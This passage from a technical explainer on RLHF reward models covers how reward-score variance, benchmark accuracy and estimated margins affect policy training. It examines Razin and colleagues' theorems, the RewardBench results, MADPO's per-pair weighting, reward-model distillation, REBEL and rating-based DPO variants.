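With a KL penalty, the two models also lead to different final policies. At β = 0.1, the best policy for the first model gives A almost every time, while the best policy for the second gives it only 55% of the time.

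Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses. In the example it is 0.25 for the first model and about 0.0001 for the second. Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the time a policy needs to raise its average reward by a given amount. If V is the average variance at the start of training, that time is at least a constant times

V^(−1/3).

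The limit applies to both the true and the estimated reward. It holds because a small variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly during training. In the example, the limit is about 13 times higher for the second reward model, and the actual slowdown is 50-fold.

A second theorem, for policies with a separate parameter for each response, shows that an accurate reward model doesn't guarantee fast progress. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes progress arbitrarily slow, while another that misorders almost every pair makes progress fast. The inaccurate model works because it gives one good response a much higher score than everything else. Misordering the remaining responses doesn't matter for early progress.

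A third theorem shows that the best reward model can depend on the policy. A reward model that separates only answers a policy never gives can't help improve that policy much, but it may work well for another policy that gives those answers.

These theorems assume that training uses the raw scores. Rescaling the advantages, as Xu and colleagues did, should reduce the problem when the spread is small on every prompt, but it would also magnify any noise in those small margins.

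### The experiments on spread

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with Pythia 2.8B as the policy and an existing reward model as the true reward. They fitted five reward models to comparisons labelled by the true reward, varying the share of pairs that came from the policy itself. They also made a sixth by compressing the true reward's margins without changing its rankings. Here are four of the six, along with the true reward, after the team put all the scores on the same scale:

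| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They trained the policy with RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO. Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first two passes through the prompts, a fitted reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, its benefit levelled off sooner and could reverse, which is the over-optimisation described earlier.

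After one pass, the variance correlated at 0.83 with the increase in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's responses correlated at −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the team designed to be accurate and slow. Among the five fitted models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rose together, so those five alone couldn't show which mattered.

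The table shows a practical problem with choosing a reward model by its benchmark score. The reward model trained without pairs from the policy was the most accurate of the five on other models' responses, but the least accurate on the responses it would have to score during policy training.

High variance alone isn't enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it raised its own scores the most. But because it was inaccurate, the true reward didn't rise correspondingly. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another, as the third theorem predicts.

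### Benchmark scores as predictors

Developers often choose a reward model from a public ranking. The first widely used one, *RewardBench* (2024), tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses to prompts about chat, reasoning and safety. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies trained on them.

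Ivison and colleagues saw a similar mismatch. Training their 13-billion-parameter reward model on a larger mixture of data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average score fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, argue that moderately accurate reward models work best. They trained T5 language models with PPO to write relevant, factual and complete answers, using reward models whose accuracy ranged from 44% to 77%. For each goal, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the range. They suggest that the most accurate reward models cause overfitting.

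The evidence for a general paradox is weak, though. Chen and colleagues scored the policies with other reward models that were only 70% to 78% accurate, barely better than the best ones under test. They also picked the best results from many combinations of accuracy and training time, so some of the peaks may be due to chance. The spread of the reward scores might explain part of the result. For relevance and completeness, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable scores than the most accurate one, but for factuality its scores varied less.

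Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to predict performance better. It has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. The reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. They first tested 113 reward models on choosing the best of 16 responses from the same policy. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

It predicted PPO's results much less well, as these examples from the 17 runs show. The starting policy scored 54.1.

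| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Tülu | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 | Tülu | 55.6 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 | Tülu | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Tülu 3 | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 54.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score produced almost no improvement in its policy. Nine reward models built on Tülu 3 and fitted to suitable data scored between about 50 and 69 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation between reward-model and policy scores among these nine was about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few runs. The benchmark was still useful for identifying very bad reward models. One that scored 6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, lowered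 its policy's average to 38.0.

The third and fifth rows give the cleanest comparison, because the two reward models were trained on the same data with the same learning rate and number of passes. Starting from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of Tülu 3 raised the benchmark score by 9.4 points and lowered the policy's result by 3.1. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should share its origins with the policy. They don't establish why, but one possible reason, based on Razin and colleagues' third theorem, is that a reward model may separate one policy's responses better than another's.

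Best-of-N sampling is easier to predict because it uses only the ranking of responses from a fixed policy. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. PPO also uses the sizes of the margins, and it moves the policy towards responses that the benchmark may not contain.

Newer benchmarks try to measure more than the final choice. *R-Align* (2026) reports that the accuracy of generative reward models' verdicts was a weak predictor of the quality of the policies trained with them. A score that also counted the models' written reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on one dataset, HelpSteer3. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores match best-of-N and PPO results more closely than those of other benchmarks.

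Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than download the model itself, so that they can train their own from the same base model as their policy. Razin and colleagues' results suggest also sampling responses from the policy before a long training run, to measure how accurately the reward model ranks them and how far apart their scores are.

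## Margin-adaptive DPO: putting estimated margins into a direct loss

A reward model estimates how much better one response is than another (the margin), but a DPO training pair records only which response was preferred. Several methods add estimated margins to a direct loss, so developers can use a reward model without reinforcement learning. One of them, MADPO, from Rho's *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to the comparisons, freezes it, and uses its margins to weight each pair in the DPO loss.

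MADPO is motivated by an earlier finding that the best β depends on the pair. Pairs with a large margin do better with a large β, which keeps the policy from becoming overconfident, while pairs with a small margin need a small β or the policy barely learns from them. β-DPO adjusts β for each batch according to the batch's average implicit margin. Rho objects that a batch can mix easy and hard pairs, and that a very low average can make β negative, which would train the policy to prefer rejected responses. MADPO instead makes the adjustment separately for each pair.

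### The weight on each pair

Let m be the reward model's margin for the preferred response over the rejected one. It is negative when the reward model disagrees with the annotator. The loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ w(m) log σ(h_w − h_l),

where h_w and h_l are again the two responses' implicit rewards. The weight depends on a coefficient c:

c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / (1 + k·exp(λ(|m| − τ))), where k = (c_max − 1) / (1 − c_min),

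w(m) = σ(c·m) / σ(m) if m > −τ, and w(m) = 1 if m ≤ −τ.

The coefficient is close to c_max (above 1) for small margins, exactly 1 at the threshold τ, and close to c_min (below 1) for large margins. The parameter λ sets how sharply the coefficient changes around τ.

In the table, c_max = 4 and τ = 5 are among the values Rho tried, while c_min = 0.2 and λ = 2 are illustrative.

| Estimated margin m | Coefficient c | Weight w |
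|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.41 |
| −0.5 | 4.0 | 0.32 |
| −2 | 4.0 | 0.003 |
| −8 | 0.2 | 1 |

When the reward model scores the preferred response higher, the weight stays between 0.5 and 2. The weighting has a larger effect when the reward model scores the rejected response higher. A pair where it does so by 2 points gets almost no weight in the loss, but a pair where it does so by 8 points gets full weight.

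### The margin the policy learns

Suppose the reward model is correct and prefers the first of two responses by m. Annotators then pick the first with probability σ(m). If u is the policy's implicit margin for the first response, the expected loss over both possible labels is

−σ(m)·w(m)·log σ(u) − σ(−m)·w(−m)·log σ(−u),

which is lowest at

u = log[σ(m)·w(m) / (σ(−m)·w(−m))].

For a pair whose margin m is below the threshold, the denominators of the two weights cancel the label probabilities, so the target is u = log[σ(cm)/σ(−cm)] = cm. With m = 0.5 and c = 4, the target is 2. About 62% of annotators prefer the first response, but the policy learns as if 88% did. If β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives both responses equally often, the odds in favour of the first response rise from 148 to 1 under DPO to about 485 million to 1.

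**A high-margin pair.** For m = 8 and c = 0.2, the same formula would give a target of 1.6. Rho states it for every pair, but the proof covers only low-margin ones. Beyond the threshold, the contradicting label has a weight of 1, so the target becomes

u = log[σ(cm) / σ(−m)] = log(0.832 / 0.000335) = 7.8.

The method has therefore hardly damped this pair. Since σ(cm) is never below one half, the target can't be more than 0.69 below m, even with c = 0. Rho proves that lowering c always lowers the target, but at m = 8, lowering c from 1 to 0 lowers it only from 8 to 7.3.

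Holding the margin at 1.6 would require giving the rare contradicting label a weight of about 500. Weights that large make training unstable, so Rho sensibly caps the weight at 1, but the cap also removes most of the damping.

These targets also assume that both labels occur for the same pair. Most pairs have a single label, and the weighted loss on such a pair is still lowest at an infinite margin, as in DPO. The weight then changes only the size of the gradient. With m = 8, the gradient is 17% smaller, which may still help in a short training run.

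The targets can also conflict. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, the coefficients in the example give a target of 7.9 for each pair and 10.9 for A over C. No policy can match all three, because its margin for A over C must equal the sum of the other two, which would be 15.8. If annotators compared all three pairs, the result would depend on how often they compared each one, as it does for DPO with a limited policy.

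### What a wrong margin does

In the three-answer example, two lucky wins out of three put C ahead of A by 0.69. MADPO gives C's two wins a weight of 1.41 each and A's single win a weight of 0.18. C's lead becomes log(2 × 1.41 / 0.18), or 2.77, which is four times the original error. At β = 1, the MADPO policy gives the wrong answer 78% of the time, compared with 25% for DPO. Its mean true reward is −0.56, compared with 0.31 for DPO.

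The same weights can also offset wrong labels. If the reward model had learned from similar answers that A beats C by 2, C's two wins would each have a weight of 0.003, and the policy would prefer A by about 5.2 despite those wins. MADPO's advantage on close pairs therefore depends on the reward model being more reliable than the individual labels. Rho computes the margins on the same comparisons that trained the reward model, so the model may have fitted some of their errors. Developers could reduce this risk by fitting the reward model to one half of the data and using it to weight the other half.

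### What the robustness theorem guarantees

Rho proves that errors in the reward model can change the loss only by a limited amount. With probability at least 1 − δ, replacing the true margins with the estimated ones changes the loss on any training pair by at most

(K/γ)·√[(p + log(1/δ)) / n] + K′B·√[κ + a₂/γ + a₁a₂B].

p is the number of reward-model parameters, and B limits their size. The constants a₁ and a₂ bound the slope and curvature of the score with respect to the parameters. κ is a positive constant used in the proof, and K and K′ are also constants. As in the maximum-likelihood error bound, γ shrinks exponentially as the range of scores grows.

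The second term doesn't contain n, so for a neural network, whose score is a curved function of its parameters, it stays above zero however many comparisons there are. Rho describes κ as gentle regularisation that stabilises learning, but the loss MADPO uses to fit the reward model has no such term.

The first term shrinks with more data, but slowly for a large model. In Rho's experiment, the trainable part of the reward model has roughly 80 million parameters and there are 97,712 comparisons. The square root is about 29, and dividing it by γ, which is at most one quarter, makes it at least four times larger.

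A more basic limitation is that the theorem bounds the training loss, not the true reward of the policy. Even a perfect reward model would leave MADPO aiming for amplified margins on close pairs, so its policy would differ from the best one for the true rewards. The theorem borrows its framework from Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, who do take the further step. They assume that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in d known features, apart from a constant for each prompt, and that the reference policy covers those features well. The shortfall in true reward is then at most proportional to

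√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε),

where ε is the share of labels that random noise has flipped. A flip rate of 10% multiplies the bound by 1.25, and a rate of 40% multiplies it by 5. MADPO has no corresponding result, so its theorem gives no protection when the policy moves to responses that the comparisons cover poorly.

### The summarisation experiment

Rho tested MADPO on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for both the reward model and the policy. Gemini 3 Flash judged the summaries of 1,000 held-out posts. It saw each pair twice, in both orders, and a policy won only if both verdicts favoured it. The net win rate is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. These are the ranges over five sampling temperatures from 0 to 1:

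| MADPO compared with | Net win rate |
|---|---|
| IPO | +64.8 to +68.0 |
| DPO | +30.9 to +35.0 |
| β-DPO | +2.2 to +11.3 |

With 1,000 posts, the standard error of a net win rate is at most about 3 points. The lead over DPO is far larger. The lead over β-DPO is clear at the highest temperature, where it reached 11.3 points, but the smallest lead could be noise.

Rho tested each part of the method alone, measuring net win rates against the untrained Qwen model. Amplifying only the low-margin pairs gave 80% to 83%, damping only the high-margin pairs gave 48% to 52%, and DPO gave 42% to 45%. Full MADPO roughly tied with the amplification-only version, except at temperature 0, where it led by 5.2 points. This fits the calculation above, in which the damping has little effect.

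The large gain from amplification may simply come from a smaller effective β. A margin of 7, one of the thresholds Rho tried, means that 99.9% of annotators agree, so most pairs probably count as hard at that threshold. Multiplying the target by 4 on nearly every pair is much like dividing β by 4. Rho tuned DPO over β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, whereas a c_max of 4 gives MADPO an effective β as low as 0.0025 on close pairs. In a separate test with β fixed at 0.1 and temperature 0, raising c_max from 2 to 6 raised the net win rate over the untrained model from 39.0% to 58.7%. A DPO run with a smaller β would show how much of the gain comes from treating pairs differently.

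In another test, Rho checked the cap by reversing the labels on 30% of the training pairs, choosing pairs with a large estimated margin, and turning off the usual limit on gradient size. The gradients grew by orders of magnitude without the cap but stayed close to DPO's with it. The test shows that the cap keeps training stable, but not that the policy resists bad labels. A reversed label still has a weight of 1, so MADPO learns from it as much as DPO would.

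Rho didn't train any policy by reinforcement learning on the same reward model, so the experiment can't show whether MADPO uses the estimated margins better or worse than an ordinary second stage would. Rho avoided reinforcement learning because of its cost and instability. Rho also acknowledges that the results cover one model family and one task.

### Fitting the policy to the margins

A more direct use of the reward model is to make its estimated margin the policy's target. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) does this with the regression loss that Shi and colleagues substituted for PPO, the average squared difference between the estimated and implicit margins. The pairs come from a fixed set instead of the current policy, so developers can score them all before training starts, and they need no human labels. Even a pair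 with a single label has a finite target, unlike in DPO and MADPO. If the pairs cover every possible response and the policy can be any distribution, training produces the exact second-stage policy for r̂. An error in r̂ therefore causes the same damage as in ordinary two-stage training. In the three-answer example, the policy again gives C 25% of the time at β = 1.

Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version, which uses several reward models and looks for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over the reference policy. Suppose the set contains the fitted reward model, the correct one and every weighted average of the two. At β = 1, the best worst-case policy keeps C at 10%, its probability under the reference policy, because optimising against some of the reward models would raise it and optimising against others would lower it. The mean true reward is then 0.56, compared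 with 0.31 using the fitted scores and 0.69 using the true ones. The averages matter because the practical rule favours the candidate policy closest to the reference policy. With only the two original reward models, that would be the fitted model's policy, which has a divergence of 0.177, compared with 0.187 for the correct model's policy.

The team tested these methods on deliberately biased data. They labelled Reddit summaries with an "oracle" reward model, then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO on the oracle's scores. An ensemble of five reward models, trained on subsets with different length biases, did particularly well there, and the policy often ended up closest to the reward model whose bias was opposite to the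 training data's. But building this ensemble required knowing that length was the problem. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training run gave no benefit, and on ordinary dialogue data the best ensemble method beat DPO by only 49.7% to 46.9%.

REBEL, from Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, applies the same kind of regression to fresh responses. In each round it samples pairs from the current policy π_t and fits

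(1/η)·[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_t(y′))]

to the reward margin r̂(y) − r̂(y′). The constant 1/η acts like β, but the reference policy moves every round. If each fit is exact, T rounds have the same effect as a single second stage with β = 1/(ηT). With η = 1, the three-answer policy gives C 25% of the time after one round and 99.6% after ten, unless the reward includes a separate penalty for leaving the original policy. Sampling fresh responses can't correct C's score because the same reward model scores them.

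REBEL's guarantee has the same limitation. If the regressions are accurate, one of the T policies earns nearly as much reward as any policy that the sampled responses cover. But this is whatever reward the developers supply, and if it comes from a learned reward model, a policy could satisfy the guarantee while its true reward falls.

The experiments did include reinforcement learning. These are GPT-4's win rates for Pythia models against human-written Reddit summaries, averaged over three runs:

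| Method | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% |

The last three methods used the same kind of reward model and sampled from the current policy. Iterative DPO used only which response scored higher, while REBEL also used the size of the margin, and REBEL's win rate was 7 to 8 points higher. This is better evidence than the MADPO experiment that margin sizes are useful, although the two methods' losses also differ in shape. In another test, one round of REBEL and a DPO run trained Llama 3 8B on the same pairs. REBEL's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for DPO.

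### Ratings in place of estimated margins

Developers can also get margins from ratings. Viano and colleagues call the difference between two responses' ratings the rating gap, g, and propose two ways to use it. RDPO changes the DPO loss to

−log σ(h_w − h_l − (β/β₁)·g).

If annotators give both labels in Bradley-Terry proportions, this adds (β/β₁)·g to the margin that DPO would learn. A smaller β₁ therefore gives the ratings more weight but also magnifies their errors. With β = 0.1, an error of 1 in the gap g shifts the policy's margin by 1 when β₁ = 0.1 and by 4 when β₁ = 0.025.

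Their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B show this difference. They swapped the ratings of the preferred and rejected responses in up to 30% of pairs. Performance fell quickly with β₁ = 0.025 and hardly changed with β₁ = 0.1. They prove that, with the right β₁, RDPO's error bound depends on the smaller of DPO's own error and the error in the ratings. Choosing that β₁ requires knowing both errors, so they instead tried five values on one model and reused the best for two others.

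The second method, ML-RDPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds (g − (h_w − h_l))²/(2V), where V is the assumed variance of the rating errors. The paper sets V = 0.01, which assumes the ratings are almost exact. On a pair with one label, the label can move the loss-minimising margin by at most 0.01 from the rating gap, so a wrong rating easily outweighs a correct preference. The method's practical advantage is that it can use pairs without ratings, and it still beat DPO when half the ratings were missing.

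People also find it hard to give consistent numerical ratings. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, instead ask which of two preferences is stronger. Their method, DPO-PoP, requires the policy's margin on the stronger preference to exceed its current margin on the weaker one. A wrong answer pushes the policy to widen its margin on the wrong pair, but the method caps the required margin at a fixed value.

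Chittepu and colleagues' results are also a reason to be cautious about MADPO's emphasis on close pairs. When they gave weaker preferences the same representation as stronger ones, the policy predicted test-set preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the nearest baseline. Its accuracy rose on weak preferences but fell on strong ones, and they found that this trade can make the policy's own responses worse.
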